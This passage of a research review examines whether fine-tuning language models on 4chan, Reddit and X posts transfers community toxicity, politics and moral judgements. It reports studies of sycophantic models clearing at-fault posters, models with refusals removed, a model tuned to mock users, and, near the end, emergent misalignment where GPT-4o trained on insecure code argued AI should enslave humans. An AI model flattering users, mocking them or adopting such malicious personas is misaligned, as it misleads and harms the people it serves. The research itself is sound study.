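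Kilcher instead emphasised that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than both GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options are popular false beliefs, so models that have learned those beliefs from the web do worse than they would by guessing. GPT-4chan still scored below chance. The Gradient argues that fine-tuning probably made it forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly, which would raise its score without making it better informed. Training GPT-J on random strings might have raised the score further. GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write out its answers, but that version counts an answer as truthful if it avoids stating anything false, so an irrelevant reply can pass. Kilcher later said he had wanted to show that the benchmark was flawed.

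Results from a newer model support the suspicion about the benchmark. frzr-labs made *Yotsuba*, a remake of GPT-4chan, by further pretraining Qwen 2.5 7B on over two million /pol/ threads. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 56.3 to 48.5, whereas GPT-4chan's rose. Both results could have the same cause if training on /pol/ makes a model's answers more random, since that would raise a score that starts below chance and lower one that starts above it. The developers blame conspiracy theories and satire for the drop. Those may contribute, but Yotsuba also lost 8.5 points on a mathematics test, which looks more like general damage.

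frzr-labs report that Yotsuba consistently reproduces the board's tone, slang and formatting, but they give no toxicity scores. They do give results on two tests of social bias. The share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped version rose from 66.5% to 68.9%, and its accuracy on questions designed to expose prejudice fell from 49.3% to 47.5%. These are small changes for a model that has read millions of posts from /pol/. Since neither test is laid out like a 4chan thread, one might guess that most of the board's manner stays inside its threads, but tests of this kind measure associations and choices, and a model could pass them and still be abusive in conversation.

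Yotsuba's training text also lacked the pictures that many /pol/ threads respond to, a defect that would affect any model trained on an image board. The developers kept those threads, so the model learned from many replies that made no sense without the pictures. The developers think this is why the threads it generates are sometimes incoherent.

Hobbyists have since made other models from 4chan posts and measured them even less. *GPT4chan Series Release*, by v2ray, offers versions of an 8-billion-parameter and a 24-billion-parameter base model trained mostly on posts from 2023, excluding /pol/, but gives no test results. Comparing one of these with a model trained on /pol/ from the same base model could show how much of the hostility is specific to that board and how much is common to 4chan as a whole.

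Assistant_Pepe is more relevant to default behaviour, because its maker wanted a working assistant that behaves like an internet troll. SicariusSicariiStuff's *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.1 70B tuned for helpfulness and "shitposting" (deliberately silly or provocative posting), with less positivity than usual. The model will apparently mock users without a system prompt telling it to. The maker reports that it ranked first among models of its size on UGI, a benchmark of intelligence and willingness to answer. It scored 35.3 on the intelligence part, against 30.9 for Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. It also correctly answered two trick questions, one of which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The maker takes these results as support for the idea that 4chan data improves models.

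Assistant_Pepe is very weak evidence about the effect of 4chan's posts. It wasn't compared with a matched model trained on other text, and its maker chose the released version from several candidates with different strengths. A 32-billion-parameter version trained on the same data never got both trick questions right, so the data alone can't explain the result. None of the reported scores measures toxicity. Assistant_Pepe does suggest that a developer can make a model troll by default, but its maker was aiming for that tone, and the results don't separate the effect of 4chan's posts from that of the other choices.

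The catalogue entry for the 8-billion-parameter version, Featherless' *Assistant Pepe 8B* (2026), lists its starting point as an "abliterated" model, meaning one already altered to refuse fewer requests. Some of its lack of restraint therefore predates this training.

### Did the models learn rudeness or lose their politeness?

A chat model that turns rude after fine-tuning on a forum may just have lost some of its safety training. That loss could account for much of what happens to chat models, but it can't explain the six-community results, because GPT-Neo is a base model and had no safety training to lose. It also can't explain why r/wallstreetbets and ChristianChat had such different effects.

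Hawkins and colleagues provide figures for judging how much. For four of the six chat models that they fine-tuned on the harmless Dolly data, they also tested the base model that the developers had started from:

| Toxic replies | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
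| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the models may have been forgetting their safety training or learning from the new text. If they were forgetting, each should drift back toward its own base model's rate. If they were learning, all of them should end up at a similar rate after training on the same dataset.

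Two models fit the first prediction well. Llama-3.1-8B returned 86% of the way to its base rate and Gemma-2-2B returned 90%. The other two do not fit, because Gemma-2B went far past its base rate and Llama-2-7B moved slightly away from its own. The model with the highest base rate finished with the lowest toxicity, and the one with the lowest base rate finished with the highest. The second prediction has some support, as the gap between the most and least toxic models narrowed from 5.7 points to 3.0. But the base models' rates were already fairly close together, so a return to them would also have narrowed the gap. Four models are too few to settle which prediction is right, and both processes may have contributed.

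If the models learned anything from Dolly, it may have been to do what a prompt asks, even when the prompt invites abuse, as many of the test prompts did. They probably did not learn to be rude.

The toxicity of models that other developers had fine-tuned and shared online was no easier to predict. A version of Llama-3.1-8B adapted for Chinese gave toxic replies to 10.2% of the severely toxic prompts, compared with 7.2% for the original chat model, while a version adapted for German gave them to only 5.7%. An "uncensored" Llama-2-7B gave toxic replies to 10.0% of all prompts, but an abliterated Gemma-2-2B did so for only 0.8%, compared with 0.6% before the alteration. So a model can lose its refusals without becoming much more toxic. If the same was true of the base model for the 8-billion-parameter Assistant_Pepe, its trolling came mostly from later training, though one small model from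 another family is weak evidence.

Losing safety training can make a chat model about as toxic as its base model, or somewhat more toxic, as happened with Gemma-2B. GPT-Neo had no safety training to lose, but training on r/wallstreetbets still raised its mean toxicity more than sixfold. A chat model trained on the same subreddit would probably both lose safety training and pick up toxicity from the posts. Comparing it with copies trained on ChristianChat and Dolly would help separate the two effects.

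### How closely do newer models match human posts?

Since 2025, several groups have fine-tuned newer models on social media posts, often to create artificial users for social science, so they measure where the imitation falls short. Their prompts usually name the community, show the user's earlier replies or ask for a social media post. The results therefore describe how the models write in a community setting, and don't establish whether the same models would also write a cover letter differently.

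Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026), in *RedditPersona*, collected 16 million comments from 112 subreddits about city life and well-being. They fine-tuned IBM's Granite 4.1-3B on replies from the ten largest, naming the subreddit in the system prompt. Then they compared the sentiment of the model's replies with that of real comments, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M, this is

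JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

and it is zero when the two are identical. The divergence was 0.302 for the untrained model and 0.067 after training with the subreddits named. A second version, trained on all the communities' comments together without naming any of them, reached 0.090. So learning how people write on these subreddits in general accounts for about 90% of the improvement:

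(0.302 − 0.090) / (0.302 − 0.067) = 90%

The pooled version is not a proper control corpus because it includes the ten communities' own comments, and it had a smaller test sample. Still, the figures suggest that one community's apparent tone can be mostly the tone of the whole platform. These subreddits also share a broad subject and are probably fairly similar. Local differences could be larger between communities as unlike as r/wallstreetbets and a Christian forum.

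The generated replies reflected some differences between subreddits. Ghaffari and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the ten subreddits a generated reply was meant for. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.262, compared with about 0.1 for guessing. When they grouped people by what they wrote about instead of where they posted, the score fell to 0.132. But the classifier used only word frequencies, so it may have recognised a subreddit's common topics and place names more than its norms.

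Fine-tuning on posts from X made a model's replies noticeably more humanlike. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (Münker, Schwager and colleagues, 2026) used political posts in English and German from the first half of 2023. The researchers showed Qwen3 8B three posts with a user's replies and asked it to reply to a fourth post as that user. They compared the model given only this prompt with a version also trained on 5,000 such examples. They excluded the most prolific repliers, which should have kept a few people from setting the style.

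Before fine-tuning, the model was too positive and wrote more complicated sentences than people do. Fine-tuning brought its replies closer to human ones on every measure, but by different amounts. In German, a measure based on how the texts cluster by meaning rose from 0.80 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match), while one based on features such as readability, emotion and moral language rose only from 0.79 to 0.80. When a classifier sorted English texts into human, prompted and fine-tuned, its F1 score was 0.80 for the prompted replies and 0.64 for the fine-tuned ones, where guessing would give about 0.33. Fine-tuning thus made the model's posts harder to recognise, but they were still distinguishable from human posts.

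Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had less success with fine-tuning. They had nine open models reply as particular users of X, Bluesky and the subreddit r/politics. They started with a bare prompt, then added in turn a description of the user, ten of the user's earlier replies, relevant older posts, and finally fine-tuning. After each stage, they tested how well a classifier could tell the models' replies from human ones. With only the description, it was right at least 85% of the time. The ten replies lowered its accuracy by 2 to 6%, and the older posts by another 2 to 10%. Fine-tuning had mixed effects and made some models easier to detect. Even with the best setups, the classifier was right about 70–80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

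The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Pagan and colleagues' study, the models that gained most from fine-tuning were instruction-tuned, meaning they had already been trained to act as assistants. Qwen3 8B, which Münker and colleagues used, is also instruction-tuned. Base models were harder to detect from the start, and fine-tuning made several of them easier to detect. Much of the effect of fine-tuning on a chat model is probably to remove the assistant's manner, which base models never had. That would be the same process as the loss of safety training, but affecting ordinary tone instead of toxicity. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was also no more convincing than the small models.

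As the replies became harder to detect, they also became less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. The median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on r/politics and from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky. A model can evidently learn to sound like a member of a forum without learning what that member would say, though the forum's general style matters more to whether the model imports the community's norms.

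Emotion was the hardest part of tone to copy. For nearly every model on all three platforms, Pagan and colleagues found that toxicity was among the most useful clues for telling its posts from human ones. After the best combination of prompting and training, toxicity became even more important on X and Reddit, while hashtags and emojis, which had been useful clues on X, mattered less. The gap in toxicity had not necessarily grown, since a gap that stays the same becomes relatively more important as others disappear. The importance scores also don't show whether the models were too mild or too harsh. Too mild seems more likely given how developers train assistants, but models can also be too harsh. *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) prompted models with Reddit users' past comments and found that the imitations had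 too little joy and too much anger. The study involved no fine-tuning, so the anger reflects what the models had already learned about how people talk on Reddit.

A chatbot meant to calm arguments could do its job worse if it picked up even some of a forum's tone. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) trained models to answer toxic Reddit comments constructively, and one of its training sets was about 5,000 comment-and-reply pairs from five busy political subreddits. Because the model might pick up a confrontational style from these exchanges, the researchers scored the training data for toxicity with Perspective. This is a sensible first check, but it measures only how toxic the source is. In Wald and Pfahler's experiment, models trained on two collections about the same disease from the same website still differed in toxicity, so developers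 also need to score what the model writes after training.

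## Do the community's opinions and values come across too?

A model could pick up a forum's insults or its opinions without picking up both. Most experiments on opinions use American party politics, where surveys give an independent record of what each side thinks.

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *COMMUNITYLM*, trained one copy of GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, on tweets by Republicans and another on tweets by Democrats. They inferred the party of about a million active US users of Twitter (now X) from the politicians each user followed. Users counted as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones, and as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones. They trained each model on 4.76 million tweets posted no later than April 10, 2020.

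On that day the American National Election Studies, an academic survey, began asking 3,080 adults to rate 16 public figures and 14 groups on a scale from 0 to 100. For each of these 30 items, the researchers gave both models the start of a sentence, such as "Joe Biden is the", and collected 1,000 completions from each. A classifier scored the sentiment of every completion as −1, 0 or 1. If the Democratic model's average was higher, the researchers counted that as a prediction that Democrats liked the item more, and they checked it against the survey. They tried four sentence openings and compared the results with simpler methods:

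| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 70.0% |
| Counting which side mentions the item more | 53.3% |
| Average sentiment of real tweets containing the full name | 86.7% |
| Average sentiment of real tweets containing the surname or a short form | 93.3% |
| Untouched GPT-2, told which party to speak for | 72.0–77.3% |
| GPT-3 Curie (larger, no partisan training), told which party to speak for | 83.3–93.3% |
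| Two GPT-2s trained from scratch, one per party | 86.0–90.7% |
| Two fine-tuned GPT-2s, one per party | 84.7–97.3% |
| One GPT-2 fine-tuned on both parties' tweets, told which party to speak for | 38.0–53.3% |

The best pair of models scored 97.3%, beating a keyword search by only about one item out of 30. The models averaged 29.2 correct answers over five runs, while the keyword search got 28 (93.3%). Only two of the four openings beat the keyword search, and the researchers identified the best opening on the same 30 items. When they scored sentiment with a simple word list instead, the two methods tied at 93.3%.

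The models may also have been doing something close to a keyword search. With the best opening, 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's appeared word for word in the training tweets. Some of these matches could be coincidence, since many people must have tweeted short phrases like "Joe Biden is the worst". But each model had gone through its tweets ten times, which encourages memorisation. Jiang and colleagues suggest avoiding greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. They also describe random sampling, which they must have used to get 1,000 varied completions.

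GPT-3 Curie reached 93.3% with its best opening when the researchers put "As a Republican, I think" or the Democratic equivalent before it. The model had no extra training on partisan tweets, so it had already learned a good deal about whom each party likes from ordinary pretraining. This result shows that the model knows how to speak for a community when asked, but it doesn't measure the model's default opinions.

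The two fine-tuned models provide some evidence that a community's opinions carry over. The opening "Joe Biden is the" doesn't name a party, yet the models completed it differently. Both were fine-tuned on the same number of tweets in the same format, so each serves as a control for the other. However, the test is very different from a request for a cover letter, because the opening looks like the start of a tweet and the models were fine-tuned only on tweets.

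The model trained on both parties' tweets did worse than the original GPT-2. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the two sides' sentiments cancelled out. The tweets apparently had no party labels, so there was little in the training text to link "As a Republican" with what Republicans wrote. A model trained on text from both sides that doesn't identify its source would probably blend their views.

### Whose opinions did the models learn?

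The survey also shows where partisan tweets differ from the views of a party's supporters. Republicans in the survey gave Anthony Fauci, then a leading government adviser on COVID-19, an average rating of 58, not far below the Democrats' 67. But the two most likely words after "Dr. Fauci is a" in the Republican model were "liar" and "joke", with "hero" third. Andrew Yang, a candidate in the 2020 Democratic primaries, ranked eleventh of the 16 public figures among Democrats in the survey and eighth among Republicans. Both models ranked him near the top. He also ranked high in the real tweets, first among Democrats and third among Republicans, so the models accurately reproduced Twitter's enthusiasm for him.

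The main test measures only which party is more favourable, so it can miss errors of this kind. A model could get the order right and still be far too hostile or too friendly. It would also be a biased stand-in for a whole party, because its training data overrepresents the people who tweet the most and includes only users who follow politicians from just one side.

### Continued pretraining on partisan text

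In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether partisan text changes a model's answers to a political questionnaire. They assembled six similarly sized bodies of text, three from news outlets (left, centre and right) and three from Reddit (left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning subreddits). They removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful, so that any shift would come from fairly clean writing. Then they continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each body of text.

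The researchers measured the result with the Political Compass Test, the same 62 statements that Kamal and colleagues used later. Its social and economic axes run from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and a classifier detected whether the reply agreed. RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of writing replies, so the researchers had it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

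Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest shift came from left-leaning subreddits, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news moved them by 0.64 and 0.90. Feng and colleagues think this is because news outlets often report on the economy, while arguments on social media tend to be about social issues.

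Kamal and colleagues found that neutral text can also shift scores on this test, so the size of a shift is weak evidence that a model has picked up opinions from its training text. The direction is better evidence, because a general side effect of training would be unlikely to move a model left after left-leaning text and right after right-leaning text. But the six-point shift may exaggerate the change in RoBERTa. The researchers counted an answer as strong agreement once the total probability of the agreeing words exceeded that of the disagreeing words by 0.3, so a modest change in probabilities could flip many answers.

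When Feng and colleagues trained RoBERTa on more partisan text and for more passes, it did not become extreme. Its economic scores stayed near the centre, and its social scores never approached either end of the scale. This would be expected, because training to predict words rewards matching the text, not exaggerating it. Training on text from the more polarised period after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 did, in most cases, move models further from the centre than training on earlier text.

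The researchers then fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and false political claims, using identical labelled examples for each version. The prior training still made a difference. These are the accuracy scores for hate speech aimed at four groups:

| Text used for continued pretraining | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
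| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The models trained on left-leaning text were better at recognising hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people, and those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at recognising hatred of white people. The results for hatred of men don't fit this pattern, since one right-leaning version did best and the other worst. Each side's models were stricter with the other side's media when checking for false claims. Training on Reddit text lowered overall accuracy on this task from 88.8% to 86.0% when the text was right-leaning and to 87.8% when it was left-leaning.

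Most of these differences are only a point or two, and even the overall scores varied by several tenths of a point between runs. But the differences appeared in a task with no mention of the source community, and they persisted after further training on something else. That makes them better evidence of a change in default behaviour than the questionnaire scores. They also matter in practice, because a developer who uses such a model to moderate a forum probably wouldn't think to check its political leanings.

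### Evidence from newer models

*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) studied models trained on the output of earlier models, with tweets by left-leaning or right-leaning US senators as the original data. The political lean of the senators' tweets affected the direction and size of the shift in what the models wrote. Over successive generations, though, the generated tweets drifted toward neutral content. A community's opinions may therefore fade if a model learns them from another model's imitation.

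Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, examined a language model's internal activity as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A single direction in one layer's activity separated Republican tweets from Democratic ones with an AUROC of 0.945. When Tam strengthened or removed the activity along this direction as the model wrote, the output changed systematically. Since the model already represented the difference between the parties, fine-tuning on one party's posts might only have to push it along an existing direction. Tam didn't test this, but if true, it would help explain how a fairly small amount of text could shift answers on many topics.

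Later training may influence a released model's political lean more than the raw text does. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed three base models and their instruction-tuned versions on a scale derived from large surveys of Americans. The base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B were all near the political centre, and the instruction-tuned versions were all close to strong Democrats. A base model near the centre may still have learned both sides' partisan opinions and produce a mixture of them when the prompt favours neither.

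The amount of other text therefore probably matters a lot. Continued pretraining on one side's posts can shift a model's answers, but including the same posts in a pretraining set that also contains the other side's may barely change its average position.

### What votes add

In all of these experiments the models learned from raw text, which doesn't show whether other members liked a comment or hated it. Votes carry the missing information about approval, and Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, built a training method around them. (The name is short for community preference optimisation.)

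They started with Reddit threads in which the main post asks a question, and considered only direct replies to it. They paired two replies if the later one had at least twice as many upvotes as the earlier one, and treated the later reply as the preferred answer. Early replies have more time to collect votes, so overtaking an older reply is a clearer sign of approval. They dropped pairs in which one reply had more than five times as many sentences as the other, kept at most five pairs per thread, and removed threads with adult content, images or links.

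The resulting dataset has almost 1.4 million training pairs from 187 subreddits in five groups. The 71 science subreddits are used to test differences in specialisation, such as how much detail members of r/science and r/StringTheory expect. The 11 finance subreddits differ in their members' incomes and goals. The five history subreddits include r/AskHistorians, where answers must be detailed and sourced, and the more relaxed r/History. The 63 politics subreddits cover parties, issues, countries and politicians, and the other 37 subreddits cover gender and sexuality.

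Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a base model. They first fine-tuned it to reproduce the preferred replies, then trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimisation. For each pair, this method minimises the loss

L = −ln σ(β ln [p(y₊ | r, x) / p₀(y₊ | r, x)] − β ln [p(y₋ | r, x) / p₀(y₋ | r, x)])

where x is the question, y₊ the preferred reply and y₋ the other one. The probability p comes from the model in training and p₀ from a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. The community enters as r, the subreddit's name, which the researchers simply placed in front of the question.

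At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and the model doubles the probability of the preferred reply while halving that of the other, the loss falls to about 0.626. Widening the gap between the two replies lowers the loss, so training can make a rare kind of comment that usually wins more likely at the expense of a common kind that usually loses. Next-word training on the raw thread would instead make the common kind more likely at the expense of the rare one.

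The researchers trained versions with and without subreddit names, at both stages. They showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to new questions and asked which would get more upvotes in the subreddit. The table shows how often it chose the first version in each comparison, so 50% is a tie:

| Comparison | Finance | Science | History | Politics | Gender and sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with names against fine-tuning without | 49.6% | 50.0% | 55.2% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
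| Votes without names against fine-tuning without names | 56.1% | 55.3% | 62.9% | 58.2% | 55.1% |
| Votes with names against fine-tuning without names | 57.0% | 56.2% | 64.5% | 59.9% | 55.6% |
| Votes with names against votes without names | 56.7% | 55.6% | 62.3% | 59.7% | 55.0% |
| Votes with a random subreddit's name against votes with the right one | 47.8% | 44.2% | 43.8% | 41.2% | 46.1% |

Naming the subreddit made little difference when the model only learned to reproduce preferred replies. Training on pairs helped in every group, even without names. The version with names beat the version without them in every group, and giving it the wrong name made its answers worse, most of all in politics. The wrong-name test is the most convincing because it uses the same trained model on both sides of the comparison, so the model must have learned something specific to each community.

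It is less clear how much the model learned. In a direct comparison, the version with names won 55% to 62% of the time. But when the researchers compared each version with the same fine-tuned model, names improved the win rate by only 0.5 to 1.8 points. GPT-4 may have detected a slight but consistent difference when comparing the two answers side by side. Its judgments of what communities like are also doubtful, given how poorly the related GPT-4o did on real comments in VASTU.

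Human judges gave weaker but broadly similar results. Kumar and colleagues recruited people who resembled the members of eight subreddits, and 58% of them used the subreddit at least occasionally. These judges preferred the version with names in 46.5% of cases and the one without in 37.1%, with the rest ties. The difference was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% against 27.6%. Results for history were mixed, although GPT-4's ratings showed a large advantage. The judges agreed with one another only moderately. On average, they marked 14.2% of the answers from the version with names as gibberish, against 18.8% for the other, so they may have preferred the version with names partly because more of its answers made sense.

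The experiment tests behaviour within a named community, since the best version of the model always receives a subreddit's name. The version without names is closer to a test of default behaviour, because what it learned from the votes applies to every question. But it was trained on combined votes from all the subreddits in a group, so it could not show whether a model imports any one community's norms.

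### Do upvotes measure values, humour or timing?

The rule about later replies deals with the most obvious effect of timing but can't remove every such effect. A late reply might win because somebody linked to it or because it appeared when most members were awake.

Humour is harder to separate from values because members don't say why they vote. Goyal, Lambert and colleagues found that funny comments do well on most subreddits, so a model trained on votes could raise its predicted score by becoming funnier, without changing its stance on immigration. On r/AskHistorians, it could raise its score by writing longer answers with more references.

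Before training the main models, Kumar and colleagues ran a test that gives some idea of how much votes depend on the community. They trained a model to predict which of two comments had won. In politics, it was right 63.4% of the time without the subreddit's name and 64.2% with it. In the other groups, the name added between 0.1 and 1.2 points. So most of what the model could predict about votes did not depend on being told the community. However, it could often have guessed the subreddit from the question, and the researchers found that the name helped less when this was easy to do.

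Kumar and colleagues measured predicted approval but did not classify the answers' stances. To test whether values came across, one could ask their model the same question about gun control under the names r/Conservative and r/askliberal, and have a classifier label the answers as supporting or opposing it. The model would have learned opinions from the votes as well as style if the answers changed sides, at least for use inside those communities, but only style if just the jokes and the length changed.

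Vote totals also hide disagreement among members. A reply with 200 upvotes may have pleased a large faction and annoyed a smaller one, but training treats the total as the whole subreddit's preference. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that models trained this way could reinforce echo chambers and alienate members with minority views.

### Do models judge as r/AmItheAsshole does?

On the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Members usually answer "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole", though they can also blame both sides or neither. The verdict in the highest-scoring reply becomes the official one. The forum is a good place to test whether exposure is enough to make a model judge as a community does, because its record of verdicts is huge. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*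 (2026) draws on more than 7 million verdicts from 15 million replies.

Models have almost certainly seen a good deal of Reddit. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, describe language models as extensively trained on it. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite r/AmItheAsshole posts to remove the forum's style, then asked the same model three times whether each rewritten post seemed to come from that forum. Only 7.2% passed all three checks.

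Yet models often contradict the forum's verdict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, tested small open models and reported a higher figure of 75.0%.

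Such percentages depend on what counts as a verdict, because a model can be kind to someone and still tell them that they were wrong. The scoring instructions in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) give the example of somebody who asks whether it would be wrong to send an angry email. If the model replies that the anger is understandable but the email is a bad idea, the judge must not count that as a verdict in the person's favour.

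Models also differ from one another. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven older models 10,826 posts and the forum's own definitions of the verdicts. They chose posts that, as far as they could tell, were newer than the models' training data. In one post, a woman refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her socially anxious sister. The forum blamed the woman. Two models also blamed her, two cleared her, two blamed nobody, and one blamed both sisters. If exposure to the forum determined a model's judgement, models with similar exposure should agree more than this. The seven models' combined verdicts came close to the forum's consensus, however, so the models shared some of its judgements.

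A single official verdict doesn't show how divided the members were, so Russo, Röttger and colleagues, in a 2025 preprint, compared how members' and models' judgements were distributed on 1,618 rewritten dilemmas. If 60% of members found an action acceptable and a model did so in 85% of its answers, the difference would be 0.25. The best models, which came from the GPT family, averaged 0.25, and Claude models averaged 0.28. Models were close to the members where the members agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models' average difference rose to 0.34, and even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

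The researchers also told models to answer as members of the forum, with ages and genders drawn from those that real members had given. This brought them no closer to the members than the plain GPT models were. But listing values that members often cite on the topic improved the match with members' judgements by 64.3%. Models can evidently apply the members' values when a prompt spells them out, but naming the forum is not enough to make them do so.

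The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than the members did. Their ten most-cited values made up 81.6% of all their mentions of values, compared with 35.2% for the members' top ten. Nine values appeared on both lists, but autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the members'. A model that had imported the community's values would presumably cite them in roughly the same proportions as the members.

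### Why exposure may not be enough

Leniency could itself be a crude import of the community's norms, because members clear the poster more often than they blame them. In the 2025 preprint, 63% of verdicts are "Not the Asshole", although the published version swaps the labels. A model that had learned only the forum's most common verdict would match the forum on many posts but fail on exactly the cases that Cheng and colleagues selected.

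Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested models on pairs of posts in which the two parties to a conflict each told their side. The models cleared both narrators in 62.9% of the pairs. A preference for the forum's most common verdict could produce this pattern, but so could a tendency to side with whoever is asking, which assistant training can encourage. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated affirming answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that challenged them. If developers train a model on such ratings, it can learn to favour answers that users approve of over whatever it learned from the forum.

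Some biases might still come from the forum. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,270 posts so that each person in the conflict was a man in some versions and a woman in others. Four models, including GPT-5 mini, blamed the author in only 4% to 25% of cases. Changing the author from a man to a woman reduced the odds that a model blamed the author by 9% to 52%, and changing the other person from a man to a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* cites a 2022 study in which male authors on Reddit also received more negative judgements. But the models could have learned the same bias from almost any writing about men and women, and the men on Reddit may have described worse behaviour. To measure how much the forum contributed,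 researchers would need a model trained without it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also showed that further training can bring a model's verdicts closer to the forum's without using the forum's verdicts. They had a model list the other people affected by a conflict, imagine whether each would accept a given answer, and learn to prefer answers that everyone could accept. After this training, the model cleared 34.1% of blamed authors, down from 75.0%, and cleared both narrators in 26.6% of pairs, down from 62.9%. The model itself supplied all the judgements for this training, so it could already consider the other side of a conflict but didn't do so by default.

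## Does the change spread to subjects the community never discussed?

Most tests so far have covered subjects that the communities discussed at length, such as politicians or family quarrels. Imported norms would matter more if they also affected subjects that never came up. Wald and Pfahler's r/wallstreetbets model is slight evidence that they do, since it was abusive about social groups although the forum is about share trading. But members of a forum that abusive have probably insulted most groups at some point. The best evidence that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly comes from models trained on harmful answers that other language models wrote, and forum posts may not have the same effect.

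### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. When users then asked about things unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means harmful, deceptive or otherwise contrary to what the developers wanted. The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions Betley's team had selected, but 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

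In a control experiment, the users' requests presented the insecure code as material for a security course. The answers were nearly the same, but most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. So the flawed code can't be the whole cause, and what it implies about its author seems to matter. (The same idea lies behind a remedy in which developers name the unwanted trait in the training prompt.)

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) traces the effect to the many kinds of characters, some of them malicious, that a model learns to write as from web text in pretraining. If the fine-tuning data contains bad advice, strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss, because such a character is more likely to give that advice. The character also behaves badly on other subjects, so the change spreads.

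An invented example shows the logic. Suppose that 99% of a model's answers come from a careful assistant and 1% from a malicious character. The assistant gives a dangerous answer to a medical question once in 1,000 times, and the malicious character does so half the time. By Bayes' rule, one dangerous answer raises the probability that the malicious character is speaking from 1% to

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 83%

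Training rewards a similar shift, though it doesn't apply this rule directly. If the user asks for flawed code to use in a course, either character would supply it, so the answer is weak evidence of which one is speaking.

The OpenAI team looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into very many features, few of them active at once. They compared the features before and after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair. The feature with the most influence on misbehaviour responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in web text. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it made the fine-tuned models misbehave less. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm, including one that responded to long passages of deliberately bad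 advice, which may resemble what members of r/shittyaskscience write for fun.

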